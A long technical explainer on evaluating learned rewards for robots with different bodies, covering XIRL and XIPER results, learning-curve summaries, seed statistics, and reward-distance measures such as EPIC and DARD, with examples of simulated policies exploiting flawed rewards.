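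rₜ = ln p( T(oₜ) | T(oₜ₋₁₆), …, T(oₜ₋₁) ) + β × exploration bonus

The first term is high when the translated video continues as an expert's video would. The bonus encourages the agent to visit situations that its own model of the world predicts poorly. Yang and colleagues set β to 1 throughout. In tests on three tasks, removing the bonus improved performance on some but badly hurt it on others, such as making the simulated cheetah run.

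Yang and colleagues built two suites from the DeepMind Control tasks, a standard set of simulated control problems. The Color Suite has eight tasks in which the expert is orange and the learner is grey. The Body Suite has three tasks in which the learner has a thicker body: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up from below, and making a simulated cheetah run. The policy received only images, without the exact positions that X-MAGICAL provides. They trained XIPER's policies for 10 million steps and averaged the results over three runs.

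The XIPER paper reports that XIPER earned higher true rewards than the other methods on most tasks in both suites, but it gives the final scores only in a chart. According to the chart's caption, XIPER was ahead on 9 of 12 tasks, although the two suites contain only 11. Two methods that train a classifier to distinguish the expert from the learner did poorly in both suites.

The most informative comparison is with VIPER, which uses the same kind of video prediction without the translation step. VIPER did reasonably well when only the colour changed, but its performance dropped sharply with the thicker bodies. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a larger gap between the two bodies in both appearance and dynamics.

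The evidence points mainly to appearance. Translation changes the pictures the reward receives but not how the thick body moves, so if adding translation makes the reward work, unfamiliar pictures were probably the main obstacle. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the extra thickness changed the motion. The thick and thin versions also have the same joints and can probably use much the same strategy, so the Body Suite is closer to testing a stick of a new length than a gripper.

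XIPER might struggle with a larger change of body, because its reward favours the expert's way of moving as well as the result. Suppose the prediction model had been trained on videos of the long stick sweeping blocks. A gripper that delivered one block and went back for the next would follow a sequence rarely seen in those videos, so it would probably earn a low reward even though its strategy was correct. Translating the gripper into a stick in every frame would not solve this.

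The thick body is also not fully held out. For each task, Yang and colleagues recorded 50 episodes of each body acting at random and used them to train the translation model. The reward depends on data from the new body, though not on examples of it doing the task. Requiring this data is reasonable if the new robot can safely move at random, but XIRL needed no such data.

The translation also has to be accurate. When Yang and colleagues used slightly worse translation models on tasks from the Color Suite, some running and walking tasks were unaffected, but pole balancing failed completely. A small error in the drawn angle of a pole can hide what the reward is meant to measure. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that random behaviour may never reach the situations that matter in a long or delicate task. Separately, they learned the reward from simulated videos of a robot arm and computed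 it on recordings of a real arm. It followed the true reward closely, but they did not train a policy with it.

### Separating a new body from a new appearance

In X-MAGICAL, a held-out gripper differs from the training bodies in its look, commands and strategy. If XIRL succeeds on the gripper, its reward transfers despite all three differences, but if it fails, the result alone doesn't show which difference was responsible. The Body Suite has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because thickness affects both how the body looks and its physics.

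A simulator lets the designer change a body's appearance and dynamics separately. The designer can test appearance alone by drawing the cheetah thicker while keeping the original body in the physics engine. Testing dynamics alone means keeping the original drawing and changing properties that the camera can't see, such as mass, friction or motor strength. These changes must be large enough to alter how the body does the task. Drawing a short stick as a long one would not isolate dynamics, because the blocks would appear to pass through the stick's ends, which would give the learned reward a new kind of image.

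A change of strategy is harder to isolate because it usually comes from a visible change of shape. One option is to cover the demonstrators and the learner with the same plain disc in every image, so that only the movement of the disc and the blocks differs between bodies. If a gripper learned well with the disc but badly without it, the reward would have failed because of the gripper's appearance. If it learned badly in both cases but could still learn from the ground-truth reward, the likely cause would be its different way of moving the blocks.

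## Reading learning curves and sample efficiency

A learning curve plots how well a policy does the task against the number of steps it has trained for. Zakka and colleagues use these curves to support their main claim for XIRL, which is about sample efficiency, or how few steps an agent needs to learn the task.

Learning speed is worth reporting because a mediocre reward may slow learning without lowering the final result. If several rewards eventually teach the long stick to sweep perfectly, only the number of steps distinguishes them. The number of steps also matters for training on hardware. *Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (Schmeckpeper, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) describes 75,000 steps, or 750 attempts, as a practical amount of data to collect on a real robot.

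### Three summaries of one curve

Researchers usually reduce a curve to one of three numbers. Steps to a threshold is the point at which success first reaches a chosen level, such as 80%. Final success is the score when training stops. The area under the curve adds up success over the whole of training, so it depends on both how early the agent learns and how well it ends up. Dividing the area by the length of training gives the average success along the way. For K equally spaced tests with scores R₁ to R_K, *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines this normalised area as

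(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

The three numbers can disagree. Suppose that under reward A, success rises in a straight line to 0.8 by 100,000 steps and stays there. Under reward B, it rises in a straight line to 1.0 by 250,000 steps and stays there. With areas in thousands of steps, the summaries are:

| Summary | Reward A | Reward B | Better reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to 50% success | 62,500 | 125,000 | A |
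| Steps to 90% success | Never | 225,000 | B |
| Area after 300,000 steps | 200 | 175 | A |
| Area after 500,000 steps | 360 | 375 | B |
| Final success after 300,000 steps | 0.8 | 1.0 | B |

A needs exactly half as many steps as B to reach any success level up to 80%, but the robot learns the whole task only with B. The area under the learning curve is larger for A until 425,000 steps and larger for B after that, so two experimenters with the same curves but different step limits could disagree about which is better.

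Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, advise choosing the training budget to suit the question instead of copying it from earlier work. An experiment measures early learning if the curve is still rising when training stops, and final performance if the curve has been flat for many steps. They note that shortening the runs on Atari games, a common benchmark, dramatically changes the ranking of algorithms.

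Time to a threshold is easy to understand but works badly as a measure when few runs reach the threshold. *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark for programs that operate an electron microscope with a limited dose, compares rankings by this measure with rankings by area under the learning curve. On three tasks the rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. On the fourth, where agents rarely reached the threshold of 0.8, the rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.097. The same problem could occur with a robot body that is hard to train, such as the gripper.

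Noisy tests also make agents seem to cross a threshold before they do. If each attempt counts as a success or a failure, a policy whose true success rate stays at 70% has about an 8% chance of scoring 80% or more in one 50-attempt test. Over 20 tests, it has about an 81% chance of doing so at least once. Requiring a high average over several consecutive tests makes this much less likely.

Final success has a similar weakness, because it can depend on exactly when training stops. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) measured how much each run's score varied over its last 20 tests. The typical standard deviation was between 5.1 and 21.0 points for two versions of DQN, a standard algorithm, and at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. The paper therefore takes final scores from smoothed curves.

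### Why a learned reward can beat the true one

Zakka and colleagues also trained agents on the ground-truth reward. They found that agents trained on XIRL's reward were at least as sample-efficient, whether or not the learner's body appeared in the demonstrations. This may seem odd, since a learned reward at best approximates the true one.

This is because the ground-truth reward is sparse. It stays at zero until a block enters the zone, so an untrained gripper gets no reward for approaching a block or pushing it most of the way. Training begins with 5,000 random steps, which give the gripper only 50 attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting a block into the zone, the gripper would have a 61% chance of finishing this phase without any reward. XIRL's reward, by contrast, can rise as soon as the picture looks slightly more like a finished sweep.

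The comparison therefore measures correctness and shaping together. A reward is correct if the behaviour that earns the most reward is the one the task requires. It is well shaped if it gives useful signals before the task is finished. Potential shaping can add these signals without changing which behaviour earns the most reward.

A well-shaped reward can also be wrong. The reward described earlier that measures the blocks' average height would probably beat the ground-truth reward in this arena, because it rises with every upward push, even though it contains no information about the zone. So XIRL's better performance than the sparse reward is good evidence that an agent can learn from XIRL's reward, but weaker evidence that this reward captures the goal. Training on the ground-truth reward doesn't set an upper limit on performance either, since that reward can also favour a quick partial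 sweep if the simulator gives it at every step.

### Separating shaping from correctness

A dense hand-written reward is the most useful addition to the comparison. For sweeping, a designer could penalise the blocks' total distance from the zone, with a smaller penalty for the agent's distance from the nearest block still outside. This reward has the right goal and also gives the agent a signal for partial progress. If a held-out gripper learned as quickly with XIRL's reward as with this one, that would be a much stronger result than outperforming the sparse reward. The designer would first need to check that all four bodies reliably learn to finish the task with the hand-written reward.

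Final success after long training is useful to compare because extra steps can make up for poor shaping but not for a wrong goal. If a gripper's success rate levels off at 0.8 under the learned reward but reaches 1.0 under the dense one, the learned reward probably favours some incomplete result. A low, flat curve under the sparse reward may instead mean that the agent never found any reward to learn from.

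The designer should also train a seen body on the same frozen reward. In the gripper test, this means training the short stick on the reward learned from all three sticks. Because some bodies find sweeping easier than others, the designer should compare each body's result with that body's own result under the dense reward. Suppose the short stick reaches 90% of its dense-reward area with the learned reward, but the gripper reaches only 50%. The extra loss would then be specific to the new body. If both figures were 50%, the learned reward would work poorly even for a body it was learned from, and the change of body would not be the main problem.

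Zakka and colleagues report results for the sparse reward and the rival learned rewards, but not for a dense hand-written one. Their same-embodiment tests come close to the last control, but they use a reward whose training data included the learner's own body, so the reward changes along with the setting.

### The human-video test and its borrowed curve

In the State Pusher experiment, a simulated Sawyer arm learns from real videos of people to push a puck towards a target. The sparse ground-truth reward is 1 when the puck is within three centimetres of the target and 0 otherwise. Zakka and colleagues trained one XIRL encoder on the human videos and another on five demonstrations in which a person steered the simulated arm. They compared both encoders with the sparse reward and with RLV, which Schmeckpeper and colleagues had introduced.

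RLV stores the videos alongside the robot's own experience, estimates which robot action would have produced each change between frames, and gives the last frame of each video a large reward. The robot's own attempts still receive the true sparse reward, whereas XIRL's policies train on the learned reward alone.

Both XIRL encoders improved on the sparse reward and on RLV. Zakka and Zeng add that the version trained on human videos reached 80% of "the total performance" roughly 85% faster than RLV. But Zakka and colleagues did not run RLV themselves. They copied its curve from the earlier paper, which used a different implementation of soft actor-critic. The settings differed too:

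| Setting | XIRL experiment | RLV experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Units per hidden layer (policy with position input) | 1,024 | 256 |
| Examples per update | 1,024 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Random steps at the start | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Any of these could change how fast an agent learns, whatever its reward. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows how large such effects can be. On a block-pushing task, changing one setting that limits how far each update can move the policy raised the scores of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them above a method that had scored higher.

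Differences in how researchers measure the score can be just as misleading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined a published result in which the method CURL appeared to beat another, DER, on Atari games. When they evaluated DER the way CURL's developers had evaluated CURL, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

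The RLV and XIRL experiments also used different data. In their State Pusher test, Schmeckpeper and colleagues gave recordings of a simulated robot to RLV. Their pushing test with human videos used a harder version of the task, in which the policy had to learn from images. XIRL's policy received exact positions and a reward learned from human videos, and Schmeckpeper and colleagues published no RLV curve for that combination.

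Comparing each method with its own baseline is safer. Using the same implementation of soft actor-critic, RLV needed 30% as many steps as training with the sparse reward alone in State Pusher, and 50% as many in the pushing test with human videos. For XIRL, the best baseline is the sparse reward, which Zakka and colleagues ran on their own system. They report an improvement but give no ratio, and because the baseline reward is so sparse, the improvement may again come mostly from shaping.

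The 85% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean 85% fewer steps, in which case RLV needed more than six times as many, or 85% more progress per step, in which case RLV needed less than twice as many. "Total performance" could mean the same score for both methods or each method's own final score. In the earlier example, reward A reaches 80% of its own final score at 80,000 steps, when success is only 0.64.

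Neither XIRL nor RLV needs people to label matching frames in human and robot videos, although Zakka and colleagues list this as a further advantage of XIRL. In a correction to the RLV paper, Schmeckpeper and colleagues explain that a bug had led them to say RLV used such pairs, when none of their experiments did.

### The "2 to 4 times" claim

Zakka and Zeng say in their introduction that XIRL's rewards make learning on new bodies roughly 2 to 4 times more sample-efficient than alternative methods. In the caption to their same-embodiment curves, they give the same figure only for the short stick and the gripper, and only against "some of the baselines". They give no figure in the caption to the cross-embodiment curves, saying only that XIRL "performs favorably".

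The multiplier is therefore best read as a result about bodies that were among the demonstrators. The held-out curves may show a similar advantage, but neither the paper nor the article specifies at what success level to measure it. A reward can have a twofold advantage at one level and still never reach a higher one, as rewards A and B show.

Unequal training budgets make a single multiplier even harder to interpret. They range from 75,000 steps for the long stick to 500,000 for the short stick and gripper. The range is narrower in attempts, from about 1,500 to 5,000, because the long stick's attempts are shorter. If XIRL reached the threshold with the long stick at 30,000 steps and a rival had not reached it by 75,000, the experiment would show only that XIRL was at least 2.5 times faster, and the true ratio could be 3 or 30. Averaging that lower bound with an exact ratio from the gripper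 would give a number with no clear meaning.

Each multiplier also depends on how well the researchers tuned the baselines. Zakka and colleagues list the range of settings they considered for XIRL, but only the final values for the goal classifier, LIFS and TCN. The number of training iterations differs between the baselines, which suggests some tuning, but readers can't tell whether it was equally thorough. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, DQN with settings tuned for another task looked much worse than a supposedly new algorithm on a simulated lunar landing task, but it improved greatly once they retuned it.

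### What five seeds can show

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". Each XIRL curve is based on five seeds, which is still few when an occasional run fails completely.

Suppose five grippers trained on the same reward finish with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.8, although no gripper scored 0.8. The standard 95% confidence interval for a mean is

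mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, n is the number of seeds, and t is a multiplier that grows when there are few of them. Here s is 0.447 and t is 2.776, so the result is 0.8 ± 0.56. This runs from 0.24 to an impossible 1.36, because the formula assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped.

The bootstrap avoids that assumption. A computer draws five scores at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the means. If the question is how often a new seed would succeed at all, a Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, is more suitable. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses both kinds for its 50 seeds. Applied to five seeds, the three methods give:

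| 95% interval | Scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| t-interval for the mean | 0.24 to 1.36 | 1 to 1 |
| Bootstrap interval for the mean | 0.40 to 1.00 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson interval for the share of seeds that succeed | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.57 to 1.00 |

When all five runs agree, as in the last column, the first two methods give no uncertainty. But five runs can agree by chance. If one gripper in five fails in the long run, all five seeds will still succeed 33% of the time. Even 50 successes out of 50 leave a Wilson interval of 92.9% to 100%.

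The shaded bands in the XIRL plots extend half a standard deviation above and below the mean. With the scores in the example, the band would be ± 0.22. For any five scores, a 95% t-interval is about 2.5 times as wide as such a band, so a clear gap between two bands does not establish that one reward is better.

Training runs do occasionally fail. In a door-opening task, Schmeckpeper and colleagues found that all five RLV runs learned the best policy, compared with three of the five runs without videos. If both methods were equally reliable and eight of the ten runs succeeded, all five RLV runs would succeed by chance 22% of the time. In a navigation task that Patterson and colleagues studied, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly, so a set of ten runs had roughly a 60% chance of including none of them.

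Tomilin and colleagues trained every method on eight tasks with 20 seeds each to measure how much extra seeds narrow the 95% interval. The interval typically extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and narrowed slowly after that. On two tasks it was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first runs happened to give similar results. On the hardest tasks it still extended about 30% to either side with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned anything useful.

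A standard formula estimates how many seeds a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two rewards at the usual 5% significance level, each reward needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / Δ²

seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.05, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for trained models, calculates that a difference of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds and one of 2 points takes about 99. With the much larger standard deviation of the five grippers, detecting a difference of 20 points would take 79 seeds per reward, and a difference of 50 points would take 13. At the speeds that Zakka and colleagues report, 20 gripper runs would take about 16 hours on their desktop computer.

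### Choosing the statistics

Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that averages from a few runs often ranked them wrongly. They recommend bootstrap intervals that resample the runs separately within each task, which lets researchers pool scores from several tasks. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This mean gives narrower intervals than the median and is less sensitive to extreme scores than the ordinary mean.

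The interquartile mean can hide the failures that a test of transfer between bodies is meant to find. With four bodies and five seeds each, it drops the lowest five of the 20 scores. If the reward failed to transfer to the gripper, those could be all five gripper runs. In the single gripper example, dropping the highest and lowest of the five scores gives a perfect score of 1. Patterson and colleagues warn against removing failed runs when the failures are a property of the algorithm. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across a collection of tasks that includes some trivial or nearly impossible ones.

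A performance profile shows those runs. It plots, for every possible score, the fraction of runs that did better. For the five grippers, it stays at 0.8 for all scores from 0 up to 1, which shows that four runs succeeded fully and one failed. With so few bodies, a separate profile for each is practical. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another. Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting individual runs as well, and say that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim.

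Using the same seeds for both rewards can make a comparison more precise. If a seed places the blocks awkwardly for both, subtracting one score from the other removes some of that shared effect. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* pairs its 50 seeds this way.

The risk of a false positive also grows with the number of comparisons. Testing XIRL against three alternatives on four held-out bodies requires 12 comparisons. If no reward were better than another and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one difference would appear significant 46% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends correcting for multiple comparisons.

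### A preregistered test with 20 seeds

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used most of these safeguards to test reward transfer to a new task rather than a new body. The agent moved through a simple grid of rooms and received the task's own reward plus small bonuses for seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors. Metoyer used a computer search on two tasks to set the size and timing of the bonuses, then kept those settings fixed while training new agents on a third task, where the agent had to fetch a key and open a locked door.

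Before the search began, Metoyer published the plan for the final test, including the seeds, the comparisons and the choice of normalised area as the main measure. A run counted as solved only if success averaged at least 90% over its last nine recorded values. For runs that never solved the task, Metoyer recorded the solving time as beyond the budget of 2 million steps. The results on the new task were:

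| Reward | Mean area | Seeds that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| With a bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| With the best bonuses from a random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| With the best bonuses from an adaptive search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| With bonuses hand-written for the key and locked door | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The bonuses from the adaptive search clearly beat the first three alternatives on area under the learning curve, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence was much weaker for the number of seeds that solved the task, with a p-value of 0.053 against each alternative. Because Metoyer fixed the measure in advance, the choice could not depend on which result looked better. Together, the two results show that the agents learned faster but mostly did not finish learning.

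The first and last rows show why a dense hand-written reward is a useful control. The task reward is correct by definition, but agents learned almost nothing from it alone. The searched bonuses did much better than the task reward but still far worse than the hand-written bonuses. Metoyer had planned the last row as a reference and did not formally test the difference between the searched and hand-written bonuses.

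The study also shows that choosing between rewards using only a few seeds can inflate their scores. During the search, each candidate trained with three seeds per task. When Metoyer retrained the three best candidates from the adaptive search with ten new seeds, their scores fell by 0.096 to 0.179. The scores of the three best candidates from the random search rose slightly and overtook them.

A final experiment added an action that let the agent reset its bonuses and collect them without making progress on the task. On one of the two original tasks, the mean area fell from 0.829 without the action to 0.136 with it, below the 0.286 that agents reached with the task reward alone. The agents collected nearly the largest possible bonus, but only 4 of 20 solved the task.

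## Whether a more accurate reward trains a better policy

Policy training is slow and a reliable comparison needs many seeds, so many researchers measure offline reward accuracy instead. They compute the learned reward for recorded attempts with known outcomes and check how well the rewards match the outcomes. This shortcut helps only if a more accurate reward also trains a better policy, and two experiments on simulated robots gave conflicting results on that.

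### Measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of pairs of attempts that the learned reward puts in the right order. Kendall's tau uses the same pairs. If C pairs are in the right order and D are in the wrong order, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose four gripper attempts end with 0, 1, 2 and 3 blocks in the zone, and the learned reward gives them totals of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the accuracy is 0.83 and tau is 0.67. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 and a tau of 0.

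Mean absolute error is the average size of the mistakes in the scores themselves:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

Here r̂ᵢ is the predicted score for attempt i and rᵢ is the true score, and both must be on the same scale. A model that scores attempts worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 2, 3, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but has a mean absolute error of 1.

These measures all judge whole attempts. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions on single steps. It first removes potential shaping, so that rewards with the same best policies under all dynamics count as equal. For a step from s to s′ under action a, the adjusted reward is

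C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where A is a random action and S and S′ are random states, drawn independently. If someone adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the terms in brackets change by exactly the opposite amount. EPIC then takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

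D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls it a pseudometric because two reward functions that assign different values can have a distance of zero.

When the body changes, a reward's measured accuracy depends heavily on which steps are used to measure it. The misleading reward from the two-cart example stored cart A's outcomes under the names of its commands. Over every combination of cell and command, its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.26 on cart A's steps and 0.89 on cart B's, because command 1 has the opposite effect on cart B. An experimenter with recordings of cart A alone would think the reward fairly accurate.

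Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by following the best policy for the learned reward:

loss ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K grows when the best policies take steps that are rare in the coverage distribution. With γ = 0.99, the factor 16 / (1 − γ) is 1,600, so the guarantee is weak unless the distance is tiny. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's kind is "sound". A sound measure would limit the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, but EPIC's limit depends on the size of the reward values, which may be large on steps that never happen.

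A large distance doesn't prove a reward is bad, either. When both rewards depend only on the state, the adjustment leaves only the next state's score, up to a constant, so EPIC reduces to the correlation between two sets of state scores. A dense reward like XIRL's and a sparse count of blocks could correlate only weakly and both still train a good policy.

Because S and S′ are independent, EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible steps. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, where a learned reward's output is likely to be arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the random next states from a model of the body's dynamics:

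C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

S′ is now a state the body could reach from s, and S″ is a state it could reach from s′. The correlation step is unchanged.

EPIC and DARD, two measures of the distance between reward functions, ranked two learned rewards differently on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. Policies trained on the first reward, which was fitted directly to reward labels, earned 82.3. Policies trained on the second, which was learned from comparisons between attempts, earned 32.8. Over random actions, EPIC put the second reward slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182 for the first. DARD put the first reward closer, at 0.050 against 0.064 for the second, which matches how well the policies did.

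The size of a DARD distance is hard to interpret, though. In a second task, steering among bouncing balls, policies trained on a reward with a distance of 0.110 performed almost as well as the best ones. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unreliable when neighbouring steps earn nearly equal rewards, which happens when the reward is distance to a goal and the time steps are short. XIRL also uses a reward much like distance to a goal.

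The measures need different data:

| Measure | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau | Order of whole attempts | Good and bad attempts, with true scores or human rankings |
| Mean absolute error | Scores of whole attempts | The same attempts, with labels on the reward's own scale |
| EPIC | Single steps, after removing shaping | Steps covering what a trained policy might do, and a true reward that a program can compute for any step |
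| DARD | Single steps, after removing shaping | The same, plus a model of the body's dynamics |

In a transfer test, these attempts and steps should come from the held-out body, because recordings of the demonstrators test the reward only on bodies it was trained on. The ranking measures need some successful attempts, so someone first has to steer the held-out body through the task or train a policy for it on the true reward. Offline scoring therefore saves a lot of work when there are many rewards to compare, but little when there is only one.

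### Six rewards and a medium stick

Mattson and colleagues measured the offline accuracy of learned rewards in X-MAGICAL and also trained policies on them. To get demonstrations of mixed quality, they trained a policy for each body on the true reward and then made its actions increasingly random. This produced 600 attempts per body, 200 for training and 400 for testing, spread evenly over the number of blocks delivered. They learned each reward from the gripper, the long stick and the short stick, and held out the medium stick. They then used each reward to train policies with five seeds for 250,000 steps.

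The comparison included XIRL, trained only on successful videos, and the same method trained on mixed videos. The goal classifier was the familiar one, trained here to separate known goal images from frames of the mixed videos. The other three methods used judgements of quality, which Mattson and colleagues computed from the true reward to stand in for a person's:

- X-RLHF learns a score for each frame from 5,000 comparisons, so that the better video in a pair gets the higher total.
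- XTriplets learns an encoder from rankings of three videos, then uses distance to the goal as the reward.
- XIRL-Buckets sorts the videos into 18 groups by quality and matches frames only within a group.

The scores below come from the 400 test recordings of the medium stick:

| Reward | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy | Policy trained on the medium stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos | 0.78 | 0.84 | Swept in all three blocks, and did better than with the true reward |
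| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 0.85 | Well behind XIRL, but far ahead of XIRL on mixed videos |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 0.71 | Slightly worse than X-RLHF |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 0.76 | Poor |
| XTriplets | 0.44 | 0.67 | Poor, according to most of the paper |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.61 | 0.75 | Did not get a single block close to the zone |

The two versions of XIRL that used mixed videos show the clearest mismatch between reward accuracy and policy quality. XIRL without groups had a tau of 0.61 but trained the worst policy, while XIRL-Buckets had a tau of 0.52 and trained one of the better ones. The likely cause is the false matching of endings mentioned earlier. In a failed attempt that Mattson and colleagues plotted, the reward from ungrouped training rose sharply towards the end although the task was unfinished.

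The paper contradicts itself about XTriplets. Its discussion of policy training rates XTriplets about the same as the goal classifier, and a later discussion of the reward curves also calls its policies poor. But the section on accuracy says that XTriplets and XIRL-Buckets "far outperform" the goal classifier and XIRL on mixed videos. The first claim is more likely to be correct, since it appears in more places and matches the caption of the training curves. The mismatch between the two versions of XIRL doesn't depend on which claim is right.

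Accuracy was somewhat useful for predicting policy performance here. Ranking the six policies as the training results describe them gives a rank correlation with tau of about 0.54, or 0.44 if XTriplets did as well as XIRL-Buckets. The two most accurate rewards trained the two best policies, but among the other four, accuracy was not a useful predictor. Six methods are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

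Even the most accurate reward, X-RLHF, did not train the best policy. Its policies pushed in as many blocks as they could in one go, and the reward gave little further signal after two. Such a fault barely lowers pairwise accuracy. With 100 test attempts at each number of blocks, only 12.5% of the pairs consist of a two-block attempt and a three-block attempt. A reward that ranked those pairs at random and all the others correctly would lose about six percentage points of accuracy.

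The two columns of scores also don't fit the simple formula, since an accuracy of 0.84 should give a tau of 0.68, not 0.78. Ties are a likely reason, because attempts that never deliver a block all have a true score of zero. The columns would agree if about 8% of pairs were tied, and if accuracy counted those pairs as errors while tau corrected for them. Even a perfect reward would then have an accuracy of only about 0.92, so these figures could not be compared with accuracies from studies that leave out ties.

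### A strong correlation on simulated arms

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer link in three tasks from Robomimic, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks. The tasks were lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The reward was a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, fine-tuned to predict a progress score of 1 to 5 from the video of a whole attempt. The simulator supplied the correct scores.

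Lee and colleagues measured mean absolute error on held-out recordings for the original model and for versions saved at several stages of fine-tuning. They then used each version as the reward for training policies until the policies stopped improving. Across the three tasks, accuracy and policy performance correlated at r = 0.83, and they concluded that offline accuracy is an effective guide to policy training.

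A correlation of 0.83 means a straight line through the points accounts for about 69% of the variation in performance. Some of this correlation may come from including the original model. If it was far less accurate than the fine-tuned versions and trained far worse policies, it could produce a high correlation even if the fine-tuned versions hardly differed from one another.

The form of the reward also mattered. In a separate comparison with three seeds per curve, policies were clearly worse when trained with a reward model that predicted only success or failure than with one that predicted progress. Five levels of progress worked about as well as a continuous score.

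### How a policy finds errors that recordings miss

Offline tests check a reward only on existing attempts, whereas reinforcement learning searches for new behaviour with a higher score. If the reward is too high for some behaviour, that behaviour has the highest score.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, observed this in a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, so the learned reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, which is smallest at the mouth. The reward therefore kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

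In an idealised version, let y be the spoon's position, with the mouth at 0 and every recording at y ≤ 0. The true reward is −|y| and the learned reward is y. The two rewards are equal on every recording, so pairwise accuracy and tau are both 1, and the mean absolute error and EPIC distance are both 0. The best policy under the learned reward still misses the mouth, because that reward keeps increasing past y = 0.

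Tien and colleagues trained rewards on three sizes of dataset and tested them on 1,770 new comparisons. They then trained policies for a million steps with three seeds. Each cell gives the reward's test accuracy followed by the policy's success rate:

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.939, 4% | 0.962, 5% | 0.966, 10% | 83% |
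| Feeding | 0.891, 6% | 0.960, 44% | 0.976, 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 0.869, 0% | 0.918, 0.3% | 0.928, 1% | 97% |

With the largest dataset, the Reacher arm folded up and spun instead of reaching for the target. In the recordings, fast movement coincided with high reward slightly more often than not, and the spinning arm moved far faster than any in the recordings. The learned reward gave this policy 45.0 and a competent policy only 3.4, so the failure came from the reward rather than from policy training.

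A learned reward's errors show up when the test includes states the policy reaches. Tien and colleagues used EPIC distance to compare a larger and a smaller reward network with the true reward. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the states used to learn the reward, at 0.210 against 0.233, but the smaller one was closer on states from policy training, at 0.598 against 0.707.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward to expose this weakness. It matched the true reward in Fu and colleagues' maze, except at a distant "mirage" that gave more reward than the goal. Over random actions, its EPIC distance was 0.017, so it looked more accurate than a reward fitted to true labels, which had a distance of 0.036. But the fitted reward trained policies that scored −5.5, close to the −5.2 from the true reward, while the mirage reward led to −30.4. The mirage reward's distance rose to 0.397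 when the steps came from a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which often went round the wall and then strayed from the goal.

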